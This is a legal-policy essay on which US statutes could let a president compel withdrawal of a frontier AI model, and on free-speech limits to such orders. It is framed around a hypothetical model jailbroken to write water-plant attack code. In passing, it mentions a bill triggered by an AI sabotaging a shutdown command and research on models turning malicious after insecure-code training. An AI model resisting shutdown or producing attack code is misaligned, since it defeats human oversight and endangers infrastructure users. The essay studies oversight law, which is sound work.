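The United States has no statute like the EU's Article 93, and Congress may not pass one soon. Some people think this matters little, because a president can already use laws on defence production, exports and national emergencies to control AI. The Center for American Progress's *The White House Chapter*, written with Governing for Impact, lists the Defense Production Act and emergency economic powers among the tools the White House could use without waiting for Congress.

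The best evidence for this position is that in June the Commerce Department found an existing power it could use, sent a letter, and had two models offline the same evening. Even Mark and Scher (2025), who argue in *Governing AI R&D* that a lasting system for approving AI models needs a new statute, concede that emergency powers may let the government restrict dangerous AI in "a true emergency".

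A harder case than June's tests the position better. Suppose a government laboratory has confirmed Tarn's water-plant jailbreak, Tarn has refused to withdraw the model, and the president wants to cut off every user tonight, including Americans. American users matter because someone who attacks a water plant in Ohio may live in the state. Tarn is an American company, and the model runs on servers in Virginia.

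### Priority orders under the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so the government could make private industry supply what the country needed for its defence. Unlike export laws, the Act applies to American companies' dealings with other Americans.

CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century* describes the Act as a collection of separate powers, some narrow and some potentially broad, and warns against seeing it as a single power to take over companies. One of the original seven titles let the government requisition property, which might have allowed officials to seize Tarn's servers, but Congress let it expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. Titles I, III and VII remain. Title III pays for new industrial capacity, so it would not help the government get a model withdrawn.

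The powers depend on the meaning of "national defense", which Congress has repeatedly widened. The definition the Mercatus Center quotes covers homeland security and emergency preparedness as well as military production. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 survey of laws that might apply to AI, cites official guidance that the government can use Title I to protect against cyberattacks. A threat to water plants would therefore probably qualify.

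Title I allows the government to require companies to fill its orders before others. Officials rate a contract DO or DX, and a company must fill DX orders first, then DO orders, then unrated ones. During the COVID-19 pandemic, officials used these ratings to get masks and ventilators made on the government's schedule.

A priority order would require Tarn to serve the government first, but not to stop serving everyone else. The Institute mentions a proposal to use priority orders to secure cloud computing power during a crisis. Officials could try to use such orders to end public access to the model indirectly, by placing a DX order for all the chips that run it. But the government would be buying computing power it didn't need, Tarn could look for chips elsewhere, and a judge would probably see the order as a pretext.

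### Could "allocation" mean "stop"?

The better argument relies on another part of Title I, which authorizes the president to "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as he considers necessary for national defence. A hosted model is a service, so a literal reading of the clause might let the president allocate Tarn's service to nobody, or only to a list of approved defenders.

The Commerce Department's regulations give this reading some support because they provide for a "directive" that can make a company stop producing an item or prohibit the use of a service. But they reserve allocation for cases where priority orders cannot meet defence needs or would badly disrupt civilian supply. The Act also forbids the government to use Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, unless the president finds that the material is scarce and essential to national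 defence. Lawyers could argue about whether an AI service is a "material". Either way, these rules are about shortages, whereas the government's complaint about Tarn's model is that too many people can use it.

A pending bill, the DPA Modernization Act (H.R. 7688), would limit such control of the civilian market to one year, with a possible 180-day extension (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). This limit would prevent a permanent ban under Title I but would hardly affect an emergency withdrawal lasting a few weeks.

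The government has not used allocation since the end of the Cold War, and the Institute suggests that uncertainty about its proper scope may be one reason. The closest thing to a withdrawal that the Institute discusses is an order for developers who fail to meet safety requirements to prioritize other work over dangerous frontier models. It calls this approach "unprecedentedly aggressive" and unlikely. Officials still use the Act mainly to increase supply. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes recent funding for a natural gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York.

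*Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) considers whether the Defense Production Act (DPA) could be used to make developers submit their models for government testing, and concludes that this "does not fit neatly into any DPA authorities". A shutdown order is a stronger measure and would fit even less well. National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing Should Prompt* objects more broadly that if a president can restrict a new technology just by linking it to national defence, investors in any industry face a serious risk. The group wants Congress to approve new interpretations of the Act.

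Courts might also apply the major questions doctrine, under which the executive branch needs clear authorization from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political significance. Mark and Scher think the doctrine rules out a licensing system for AI models without new legislation. The doctrine is a less obvious barrier to a single order covering one product for a few days. But the government's lawyers would have to defend a reading of "allocate" that would let a president switch off almost any online service, and they would probably lose.

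Tarn would have some reason to obey in the meantime. Wilfully breaching a Title I order is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but its executives would take prison more seriously.

### Reporting and voluntary agreements

Officials have already applied Title VII of the Defense Production Act to AI. Section 705 allows the government to collect information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that relied on the Act to make companies building especially large models report on their training and safety tests, who held the models' weights, and how they protected those weights. Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) names OpenAI, Microsoft and Google as companies likely to be covered.

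This was an unusual use of section 705. The Commerce Department had mostly used it for one-off surveys of industries that matter to defence, and had last surveyed the American AI industry in 1994. The 2023 order instead required reports "on an ongoing basis". Critics objected that the Act was about production, not restriction, but the Institute considered this argument legally dubious. President Trump rescinded the order in 2025.

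Section 705 would still help in Tarn's case, because officials could demand the usage logs to judge whether withdrawing the model would do more good than harm. But the model would stay online while they read the logs.

Under section 708, the president can bring companies together to make voluntary agreements for national defence. Companies that act under an approved agreement have a defence against antitrust suits. The Institute suggests that developers could use such agreements to share information about dangerous capabilities or to pause the growth of their training runs.

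An agreement of this kind might also make a withdrawal request easier to accept. If three rival models write the same attack code as Tarn's, Tarn would lose customers by withdrawing alone, and the danger would remain. With an agreement, all four developers could withdraw together, which antitrust authorities might otherwise treat as collusion. But any of them could refuse to join, so section 708 supports requests but gives the government no power to issue orders. Section 707 protects companies from some liability for obeying orders under the Act.

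### The February 2026 threat against Anthropic

In February 2026, four months before the Fable 5 letter, the Trump administration was exploring whether it could use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide models for defence, according to press reports cited in *Defense Production Act for AI models explained*, a guide from the AI vendor Abliteration.

The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that the Defense Department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms that restricted the use of Claude for domestic mass surveillance and in fully autonomous lethal weapons. A federal judge found the designation to be an unconstitutional abuse of executive power. According to Grogan's *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), the government based the designation on procurement laws about supply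 chain security, not on the Defense Production Act.

The threat is therefore weak evidence that the Act could support a withdrawal. Congress designed the Act to compel supply, and even an order to supply would have been open to challenge in this case. A priority order normally gets the government a product sooner, but Anthropic objected to how the government wanted to use the product. An order to stop supplying a model would be even further from the Act's purpose.

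### A power that keeps expiring

Most of the Act's powers expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends them again. A short clause in a government funding bill set that date (Congressional Record, 2026). The bill became law on 2 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

Congress has been extending the Defense Production Act for months at a time. It let the powers lapse in October and November 2025, revived them until 30 January 2026, and then extended them to 30 September and again to December. H.R. 7688 would extend them for five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. Sections 707 and 708 are among the few provisions that never expire, according to its *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025).

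If officials had discovered Tarn's jailbreak during last autumn's lapse, the president could have approved a voluntary agreement but could not have issued a priority or allocation order. Relying on the Act instead of a new statute still requires Congress to renew parts of it regularly.

### Export controls as an off switch

Export controls are the only one of these powers that has taken a frontier model offline. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS keeps a list of more than 3,000 items that need a licence for some or all destinations. Its end-use rules also cover unlisted items if the exporter knows or suspects that someone will use them for purposes such as building missiles or chemical weapons.

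The end-use rules let BIS send an "is informed" letter when it thinks an export risks a prohibited use. In August 2022, it sent Nvidia such a letter about sales of certain chips to China and Russia. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the use of such a letter against Anthropic as the first known case of export controls on a particular frontier model. Trump had already rescinded a Biden-era rule that briefly put model weights on the control list.

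A letter could reach Tarn within hours, but it would not legally require Tarn to cut off Americans. The deemed-export rule covers most foreigners in Ohio, but not US citizens or lawful permanent residents. Americans lost access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not separate them from its foreign users.

If Tarn had checked its users' passports, it could have obeyed the letter and kept serving every American, including the one planning to attack the water plant. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to consider whether they need controls based on AI users' nationality, and to trace every internal tool that sends prompts to a restricted model. As more companies follow such advice, the next letter becomes less likely to shut a model down for everyone.

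Foreign customers would still bear the full effect. Woodward and Rogoyski write in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) that businesses and government users in allied countries lost Anthropic's models without warning or contractual remedy. With Tarn's passport check in place, a letter could cut off a British water company that used the model to defend itself while leaving its attacker in Ohio connected.

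Another BIS rule requires Americans to get a licence before they "support" certain foreign weapons programmes or military intelligence services. "Support" includes almost any service they know may help. The Institute reports an argument that giving someone access to an AI model could sometimes count as support. If so, BIS might be able to regulate Tarn's conduct without deciding whether its model is an exported item. But officials would still need a link to a prohibited foreign use, which they would not have if the user were a criminal working alone in Ohio.

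### Is remote use of a model an export?

Even the power over foreign users is uncertain. When a customer in Lyon types a prompt, Tarn's servers in Virginia process it and send back text. Rozenshtein considers what, if anything, Tarn has exported.

The weights are the clearest example of controlled technology, but they never leave the servers. A control on them would mainly affect the developer's foreign employees, some of whom might be best able to fix the flaw.

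Officials would have a stronger case for controlling Tarn's answers. Export rules define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and those items include software for conducting cyberattacks. Working attack code might therefore qualify, but ordinary answers such as recipes would not. That would justify requiring Tarn to block dangerous answers. To justify blocking all foreign use, officials would have to argue that Tarn's filters are too weak to separate attack code from ordinary answers. Anthropic and the government disagreed about this question in June.

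Officials could also treat access to the running model as the export. Rozenshtein finds it "far from clear" that the current rules allow this, because export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software over the internet. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to bring such access under the rules. The bill also needed Senate approval and had not become law when Rozenshtein wrote in mid-June.

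A developer could cite the bill in court and ask why the House voted for a power the government already had. The government could answer that a vote by one chamber in 2026 is poor evidence of what Congress meant in 2018. If the bill became law, it would strengthen the government's legal case for authority over the customer in Lyon, but the rules would still not cover the customer in Ohio.

A developer would also struggle to get a court to hear the case. The 2018 Act exempts export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge an agency's decision as arbitrary. The developer would instead have to argue that the letter violated the Constitution or went beyond anything the statute allows. In June the Commerce Department lifted its controls after eighteen days, which left little time for a court to rule.

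Supporters of existing powers can argue that an order with a doubtful legal basis may still take a dangerous model offline on the first night, because a company facing criminal penalties will usually obey first and argue later, as Anthropic did. But this argument works equally well for an order that officials should never have issued. A developer that could check its users' citizenship could also comply fully while keeping the model available to Americans.

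### Two older emergency statutes

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 allows a president who has declared a national emergency to "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" transactions that involve a foreign country or national. By the Institute's count, presidents had used it as the sole or main statute in 65 of the 71 emergencies declared under the National Emergencies Act. A president might not even need to declare a new emergency for a cyber threat. In 2023, Biden used a 2015 emergency over foreign cyberattacks to order rules requiring cloud companies to identify their foreign customers.

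The statute requires the threat to come wholly or substantially from abroad, which would be hard to show for an American model with an American attacker. It also exempts personal communications and "informational materials". In 2020, the first Trump administration used the law to try to shut down the Chinese-owned video app TikTok in the United States, but two federal judges blocked the restrictions because they probably went beyond what these exemptions allow. Congress passed a separate law on the app in 2024. Tarn would have a stronger case than TikTok because it has no foreign owner. A chatbot's answers are less certain to count as informational materials, although much of what people ask for would seem to fit.

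Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 comes closest to an off switch. In a national emergency, the president may close devices that emit radio waves within a certain range of frequencies and are "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". The Institute says this could arguably cover most of the computers and data centres behind AI, but adds that no president has ever used the power and that courts might not accept that reading. The same section lets the president close facilities for wire communication, which describes an internet-connected data centre somewhat better, but he must first proclaim a state or threat of war. That would be an extraordinary response to a jailbreak. Ball and Frazier reject both this Act and the 1977 Act as a basis for compulsory testing of AI models, because courts would probably reject such stretched readings.

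### How the powers compare

None of these laws clearly authorizes the president to cut off Americans' access to Tarn's model. The allocation power and section 706 could be used to do so only under untested interpretations, while export controls and the 1977 emergency law require a foreign connection. A president who wanted to act immediately would probably still send Tarn an export-control letter, hoping that it could not separate foreign users from Americans and would have to withdraw the model from everyone.

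| Power | What it reaches | Speed | Court review | Likely weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act: priority orders | Contracts with American companies | Probably days | Ordinary challenge to an agency's decision | Puts the government first in the queue but does not stop service to others |
| Defense Production Act: allocation | Materials, services and facilities in the United States | Unclear, as no one has used it since the Cold War | Ordinary challenge to an agency's decision | Rules written for shortages; expires on 11 December 2026 unless extended |
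| Export controls ("is informed" letter) | Foreign persons anywhere, including in the United States | Hours, as in June 2026 | Very narrow | Does not cover Americans; remote use may not be an export |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Transactions with a foreign connection | Potentially hours once an emergency is in force | Available; judges blocked the TikTok restrictions in 2020 | Needs a foreign threat; exempts informational materials |
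| Communications Act, section 706 | Some radio-emitting devices; wire facilities in a state or threat of war | Potentially hours after a proclamation | Untested for AI | Courts may not accept that it covers AI servers |

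## Free-speech objections to compelled removal

A developer that challenges an export-control letter in court has few arguments beyond the limits set by the statute and the Constitution. The First Amendment bars the government from "abridging the freedom of speech". It restricts officials, not companies, so Anthropic can choose to train Fable to refuse a question, or to retire the model, without raising a constitutional issue, but one arises when officials compel Anthropic to do either.

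A judge would first ask whether the order restricts speech, a question lawyers call coverage. If it does, the judge would then decide how strong the government's reasons must be. Coverage is hard to settle for a language model because several things might count as speech: the code its engineers write, the trained weights, the text the model produces, and the company's decisions about what the model should and should not write.

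### Code and weights

The idea that code is speech comes from two lawsuits over export controls. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program, but the rules required him to get a licence first. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999). It reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the human-readable text of a program, to explain ideas to each other. The Sixth Circuit went further in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). It compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate, and held that the First Amendment protects source code.

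Neither case binds a court reviewing a withdrawal order in Washington or California. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the *Bernstein* opinion to rehear the case but never reheard it. The *Junger* court left a lower court to decide whether the export rules could stand.

A newer ruling is less favorable to treating code as speech. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for 3D-printing guns, and New Jersey made it a crime to give them to unlicensed residents. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026) held for the Third Circuit that the First Amendment does not cover "purely functional code". She rejected the comparison with music because playing a score always expresses something, whereas a program can carry out a task just by running. She said courts should consider what kind of code it is, who is using it to communicate with whom, and for what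 purpose. The company lost because its complaint lacked these details, so the court never decided whether the gun files were speech. In August Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to resolve what it calls a split among the appeals courts. Edwards (2026) reports in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* that the Court told New Jersey to respond.

Mark and Scher, whose 2025 paper examines the constitutional limits on licensing AI models, think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that train and run a model. People write these algorithms in readable languages such as Python, discuss them at work and teach them in graduate courses. The weights probably get no protection, because they instruct a machine and nobody reads or debates trillions of parameters one by one.

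The paper supports this by comparing weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, which it says the Ninth Circuit declined to protect in *Bernstein*. That is a misreading. As Krause points out, the panel expressed no opinion on object code because it had no evidence about expressive uses. Her own test supports the paper's conclusion better than *Bernstein* does. However, in a 2001 case about software that unlocks DVDs, the Second Circuit presumed that the First Amendment covers even object code when one programmer passes it to another. A researcher who publishes open weights for colleagues to study could make the same argument against an order to delist them.

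The argument that code is speech matters less for a hosted model. Tarn's customers never receive its source code or weights, so a withdrawal order deprives them only of the model's answers.

### The text a model writes

One argument for protecting a model's answers is that the user is speaking through a tool, as when someone has a model draft a campaign leaflet. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the result even if it is not quite what the user had in mind, but they doubt that courts would treat the model itself as a speaker. *Another year, another session of AI overregulation*, from the free-speech advocacy group FIRE, likewise places AI in a line of expressive tools that starts with the printing press.

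Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, bases his argument on the reader's rights. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the Postal Service held back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. The ruling rested on an American addressee's right to read a Chinese magazine, so it did not matter whether the publisher had any rights. Barthold argues that whether a machine has rights should matter just as little. He adds that officials cannot avoid the reader's right by regulating the supplier, because the Court reasoned in 1959 that a bookseller forced to censor his own shelves ends up censoring what the public can read.

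The main authority against this objection is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother sued the company behind the Character.AI chatbots after her teenage son killed himself, and the company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025 the trial judge wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character.AI's output is speech" because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model qualify (Mintz, 2025). The America First Policy Institute also doubts that the amendment covers chatbots, and asks who the speaker would be.

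*Garcia* is weak authority because one trial judge made the ruling at an early stage, and the parties settled before an appeals court reviewed it. Higher courts will probably find that the First Amendment covers most of what chatbots write, because the reader's right is so long established. But coverage may vary from one answer to the next. An essay on how cities purify water reads like any other essay, while a program that opens a water plant's valves looks like Krause's functional code. She notes that laws against distributing viruses and ransomware are not automatically unconstitutional. The argument for coverage is even weaker if the model runs the program itself.

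### The company's choices

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social media platforms could moderate posts. It sent both cases back to the lower courts, but the majority said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts under its own content rules, much as a newspaper editor does. Barthold thinks an AI company makes the same kind of choice when it picks training data, sets a model's objectives and designs its guardrails.

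*Moody* was about posts that people had written. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether the protection would still apply if a company handed its moderation decisions to an AI tool, and the judge in *Garcia* relied on that passage. Barthold replies that a test requiring a human choice behind every output would be unworkable.

The editorial-choice argument is especially weak in a jailbreak case. Tarn trained its model to refuse requests for attack code, so an order to block the jailbroken answers would enforce Tarn's own policy. Tarn would have a much stronger argument if officials told it to change what the model says about abortion or Taiwan.

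### Prior restraint and levels of scrutiny

Governments usually deal with harmful speech after it happens, for instance through a libel suit. A prior restraint stops speech before it happens, and courts are far more suspicious of it, partly because the public never finds out what it missed. A withdrawal order applies to a model already in use, but it prevents every answer the model would have given afterwards. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down an order that shut a scandal newspaper as a nuisance. The paper had already published several issues, but the order barred future ones.

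Mark and Scher distinguish two forms of prior restraint. The classic form is a flat ban on publishing something, which they think the government could defend only by showing "direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm. That phrase comes from Justice Potter Stewart's opinion in the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, which the government lost. In 1979, a trial judge did stop a magazine from printing what the magazine called the secret of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material.

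The other form is administrative, such as a rule that a speaker needs a licence. Courts allow such schemes if they include clear standards for granting or refusing the licence, a prompt decision, access to a judge, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. Mark and Scher treat licensing of model releases and API access as this form, and think it could survive a court challenge if Congress wrote these safeguards into the law.

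The government needs stronger reasons for a content-based restriction, such as a ban on posters about cannabis, than for a content-neutral one, such as a ban on loudspeakers after 10 p.m. Courts apply strict scrutiny to content-based restrictions, which must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few pass. Content-neutral restrictions face intermediate scrutiny. They must serve an important interest and not restrict substantially more speech than necessary, but the government doesn't have to choose the mildest measure available.

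Mark and Scher expect AI licensing to involve both kinds of rule. They argue that safety tests target conduct, such as power-seeking, and contrast them with the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, which changes the subject when users ask about the Tiananmen Square protests. But they acknowledge that a model's conduct consists largely of text. They also cite evidence that models trained to write insecure code became malicious in unrelated conversations. A safety rule might therefore unintentionally change what a model says about other subjects. They advise lawmakers to assume strong First Amendment protection when drafting rules.

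They also write that content-neutral schemes can do without procedural safeguards, which slightly overstates officials' freedom. In a 2002 case about permits for events in Chicago's parks, the Supreme Court waived some of the safeguards but still required adequate standards and effective review by a judge. Lutnick's letter of 12 June would probably not meet even this lower requirement. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted soon afterwards that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons. The letter also set no standard that Anthropic could try to meet. The paper's fairly optimistic view of licensing by statute therefore offers little support for the letter.

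### TikTok v. Garland

*TikTok v. Garland*, decided in January 2025, is the closest the Supreme Court has come to judging the removal of a whole service on national security grounds. A 2024 law barred American companies from distributing or hosting the video app, which had about 170 million American users, unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, sold it. The justices assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, and all nine voted to uphold the law. The Court's opinion applied intermediate scrutiny. It treated the law as content-neutral because the risk that China would collect data on those users could justify the law regardless of what they watched or posted. The justices also gave weight to the government's predictions about a harm that had not yet happened.

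A government lawyer defending a withdrawal order would cite all of this. Tarn's lawyer would answer that Congress passed the TikTok law after long debate, gave ByteDance 270 days, and let the app continue under a new owner. Tarn is an American company with no foreign parent, and one official could order its model offline in an evening. The danger in TikTok's case was data collection, which was unrelated to what people said on the app, while the danger in Tarn's case is something the model writes. The Court also stressed that its ruling was narrow and based it on the public record, not the government's classified evidence, and in June the government had made almost nothing public.

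After *TikTok*, a court will probably not strike down an order simply because it takes a popular means of expression away from millions of people.

### Two orders against Tarn

Suppose the government tells Tarn to take its whole model offline until it fixes the jailbreak, because the model writes working attack code for water-plant controllers. Now suppose the government instead lets the model stay online but orders Tarn to stop it from discussing security weaknesses in water plants.

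The government would defend the full withdrawal by citing *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), in which the Supreme Court let New York close an adult bookstore because customers were using it for prostitution. The closure also stopped book sales, but the books were not the reason for it. Tarn would cite *Near*, where officials closed a newspaper over what it printed. Tarn's model falls between the two, since the dangerous thing it does is write code. A judge would probably still treat the order as content-neutral, because officials object to what the code does to a pump, not to any idea it conveys.

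Under intermediate scrutiny, protecting the water supply is plainly an important interest. It is harder to show that the order doesn't restrict too much speech, since it also ends millions of harmless conversations. The government would need evidence that no filter yet works, and its case would be stronger if the order ended once one did. It could add that users can turn to other models in the meantime, but Tarn could reply that if three rival models write the same attack code, withdrawing one achieves little. The justices accepted in *TikTok*, however, that the government need not tackle a whole problem at once.

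The order about water-plant security singles out a subject, so it would face strict scrutiny and would probably fail. It would stop a journalist from asking whether the local plant is safe and an engineer from asking how to protect it. The withdrawal order would restrict far more speech, but it is more likely to survive because the government's reason for it does not depend on what people discuss.

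Officials could most easily defend an order that required Tarn to block only working attack code. Tarn could hardly argue that such code is an idea, and the Supreme Court has upheld a content-based restriction for national security. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), it let the government ban even training designated terrorist groups to resolve disputes peacefully. Mark and Scher stress that the government did not have to prove that either group in the case was about to attack the United States. In practice, though, an order to block attack code may restrict lawful work, because Anthropic's new classifier for Fable also catches some ordinary debugging.

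### Objections to the June order and Lieu's bill

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which backed the 1990s challenge to encryption controls, made the broadest free-speech argument against the Fable order. It wrote that code "is still speech", that people need access to software tools to express themselves, and that export controls are easy to abuse when officials impose them without clear standards. It also suspected that the administration might be punishing Anthropic, as a judge had found it did earlier that year.

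EFF's best argument is the one about standards. The encryption cases help it less, because Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish their own code, while Anthropic's customers wanted to use a service. EFF accepts that real cybersecurity risks may justify limited rules. The government could reply that the letter covered only foreign persons, and that foreigners abroad have no First Amendment rights, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2020. This reply is weak in practice, because Anthropic could not obey that evening without cutting off Americans too.

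*What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?*, by Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer in Out of Control, quotes other critics who called the controls "a prior restraint on expression justified by speculative risk". The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, described the order as the mandatory preclearance the president had disclaimed ten days earlier. Rozenshtein sets out the government's side. According to Sacks, the risk was not speculative, because a trusted partner had shown that the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon usable. The legal dispute therefore depends partly on how serious the jailbreak was, and the public evidence on that favours Anthropic.

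One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the US government on 23 June, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The San Jose company makes software for lawyers and has Canadian developers who work in Canada. It called the harm to its business "existential" and argued that Fable and its outputs are "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from emergency economic sanctions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that export rules contain a parallel exception for widely disseminated software, and that both exceptions reflect First Amendment values. A judge could therefore use them to protect speech without ruling on the Constitution. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, so the company no longer needed a court to do the main thing it wanted.

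A developer could challenge a shutdown order under Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act on First Amendment grounds, although the bill's critics have concentrated on other problems, such as a Washington Examiner writer's claim that a kill switch would cause the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. The government would have a better answer than it had in June, because the bill's triggers, such as ten deaths or sabotage of a shutdown command, do not depend on the subject of the model's output. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit, which would hear appeals, rejected a free-speech challenge to a ban on tools for bypassing copyright locks because the law did not target expression. The bill is weaker on procedure, because it gives the judges no deadline.

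Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, raised a different worry a month before the Fable order. China began with a registry of algorithms and safety reviews, then withheld approval until models conformed to "core socialist values". He fears that American officials who start by asking for guardrails against cyberweapons could later ask why a model disagrees with federal policy. An American court would almost certainly strike down an order requiring a model to agree with that policy, but a request might never reach a court.

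### When a request becomes coercion

The First Amendment also limits jawboning, which is informal government pressure on a company to restrict speech or services. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unfit for young people, thanked them in advance for cooperating, and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer then visited to ask what they had done about the titles. The commission had no power to ban a book, but one distributor stopped selling the listed titles. The Supreme Court held that this was an unconstitutional system of informal censorship.

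The Court applied the same principle unanimously in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had offered to overlook an insurer's other violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices held that officials may try to persuade companies but may not coerce them into suppressing speech on the government's behalf. To tell persuasion from coercion, courts consider the official's tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

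A minister may phone Tarn, share the laboratory's findings and try to persuade it to withdraw its model. The minister can probably also warn Tarn that a lawful order will follow. But officials cannot use threats to obtain what they could not lawfully order. A minister who threatens Tarn with an unrelated antitrust investigation unless its model stops criticising the government's water policy violates the First Amendment, even without issuing a formal order.

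This can be hard to prove in court. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users complained that the Biden administration had pressed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court dismissed their request for an injunction without deciding whether the pressure was illegal. Each user had to show that a particular official's pressure had probably caused a particular platform to restrict them, and that it was likely to happen again. The platforms had their own reasons to moderate, and had begun to do so before many of the contacts.

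A user who wanted to challenge OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 would have better evidence than the *Murthy* plaintiffs, because OpenAI said publicly that the government had asked it to limit the release. The user would still have to show that the request was coercive. OpenAI also released the model to everyone after 13 days, before most lawsuits could make much progress.

SpeechMap, a project that measures which topics AI models refuse, notes in *Algorithmic Prior Restraint* that the Commerce Department reviewed all of Fable's filters, including those for biology, in private talks. The department may have demanded nothing about biology, been satisfied with the existing filters, or made demands that those filters already met. Outsiders would see the same model in each case. SpeechMap argues that jawboning law cannot help because officials were worried about attack code and never aimed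 at speech.

That goes slightly too far, since a restriction can burden speech without targeting it, and courts review such restrictions under intermediate scrutiny. But SpeechMap is right that a plaintiff could not tell which filters the government was responsible for. The practical effect has been small so far. SpeechMap's early tests found changes in only a small fraction of prompts, and Anthropic had chosen to filter biology questions before the government was involved.

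Even a plaintiff with good evidence may be unable to collect damages. A civil-rights statute lets people sue state officials such as Vullo for damages, but an appeals court granted her immunity in 2025. No equivalent statute covers federal officials, and in 2022 the Supreme Court refused to allow damages suits against federal officers who retaliate against speech. Companies also rarely want to sue a government they need to work with. *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI*, from the office of Rep. Harriet Hageman, quotes a report's claim that AI companies "raced to comply" with earlier federal directives on harmful and biased outputs.

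Two bills from June 2026 would make it easier to sue over free-speech violations. The JAWBONE Act, from senators Ted Cruz and Ron Wyden, would let people sue federal officials who coerce AI providers into acting against lawful speech, and would create a system for disclosing what officials say to such companies (McKinney, 2026, *A New Bill Takes Aim at Government Pressure*). Hageman's Preventing AI Censorship Act would let citizens sue federal employees who use AI to violate their First Amendment rights. The R Street Institute supports both bills, noting that each party has watched officials use informal pressure against speech it values. The JAWBONE Act's disclosure system might help more than its right to sue, because a user cut off from a withdrawn model would still have to persuade a judge that the First Amendment protects the model's answers, a question no appeals court has yet decided.

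## Which arrangement acts faster

Courts may need months to decide whether an order or a threat was lawful, but attackers could use Tarn's water-plant jailbreak the same evening. Supporters of a statute argue that it would spare officials from spending time finding a legal power or persuading a reluctant company. Defenders of requests can reply that officials could phone the company without drafting a legal document.

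### Where the time goes

Before a model goes offline, someone has to notice the danger, officials have to decide what to do and reach the developer, and the developer's engineers have to switch the model off.

A duty to obey shutdown orders doesn't help people notice a danger. A duty to report incidents might, but only if its deadline is short. Lieu's bill would give companies 15 days to report, whereas Amazon's warning about Fable 5 reached officials by phone two days after the launch.

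The law makes the most difference to how long the decision takes. When officials make a request, the government decides first and then the company does. An order removes the company's decision but adds legal work to the government's, because officials have to show that a legal power covers the case. Let *L* be the time that legal work takes and *D* the time the company would take to decide. If everything else takes equally long, an order is faster when *L* < *D*.

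Suppose officials confirm Tarn's jailbreak at 9 a.m. and immediately phone the company to request a withdrawal. Tarn's engineers take six hours to reproduce the jailbreak, its managers take another hour to agree, and cutting off access takes three more, so the model is offline at 7 p.m. If government lawyers can instead prepare an order in four hours, Tarn receives it at 1 p.m. and the model is offline at 4 p.m. If the lawyers need two days because the statute's trigger is unclear, the request is much faster, provided Tarn agrees. Officials can also have the lawyers start drafting while the minister is on the phone, so that if Tarn refuses, they only have to wait for the rest of the drafting.

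A statute can shorten *L* by naming the authority, the trigger and an emergency procedure in advance. It can also require companies to keep a contact who can be reached at night. This would probably save little time with the largest American developers, because officials already know how to reach their executives, but more with small or foreign developers. A statute can also set a deadline for switching off a model and require companies to maintain the means to meet it. The June 2026 shutdown suggests that such a duty would save little time with a developer like Anthropic.

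### ChatGPT in Italy

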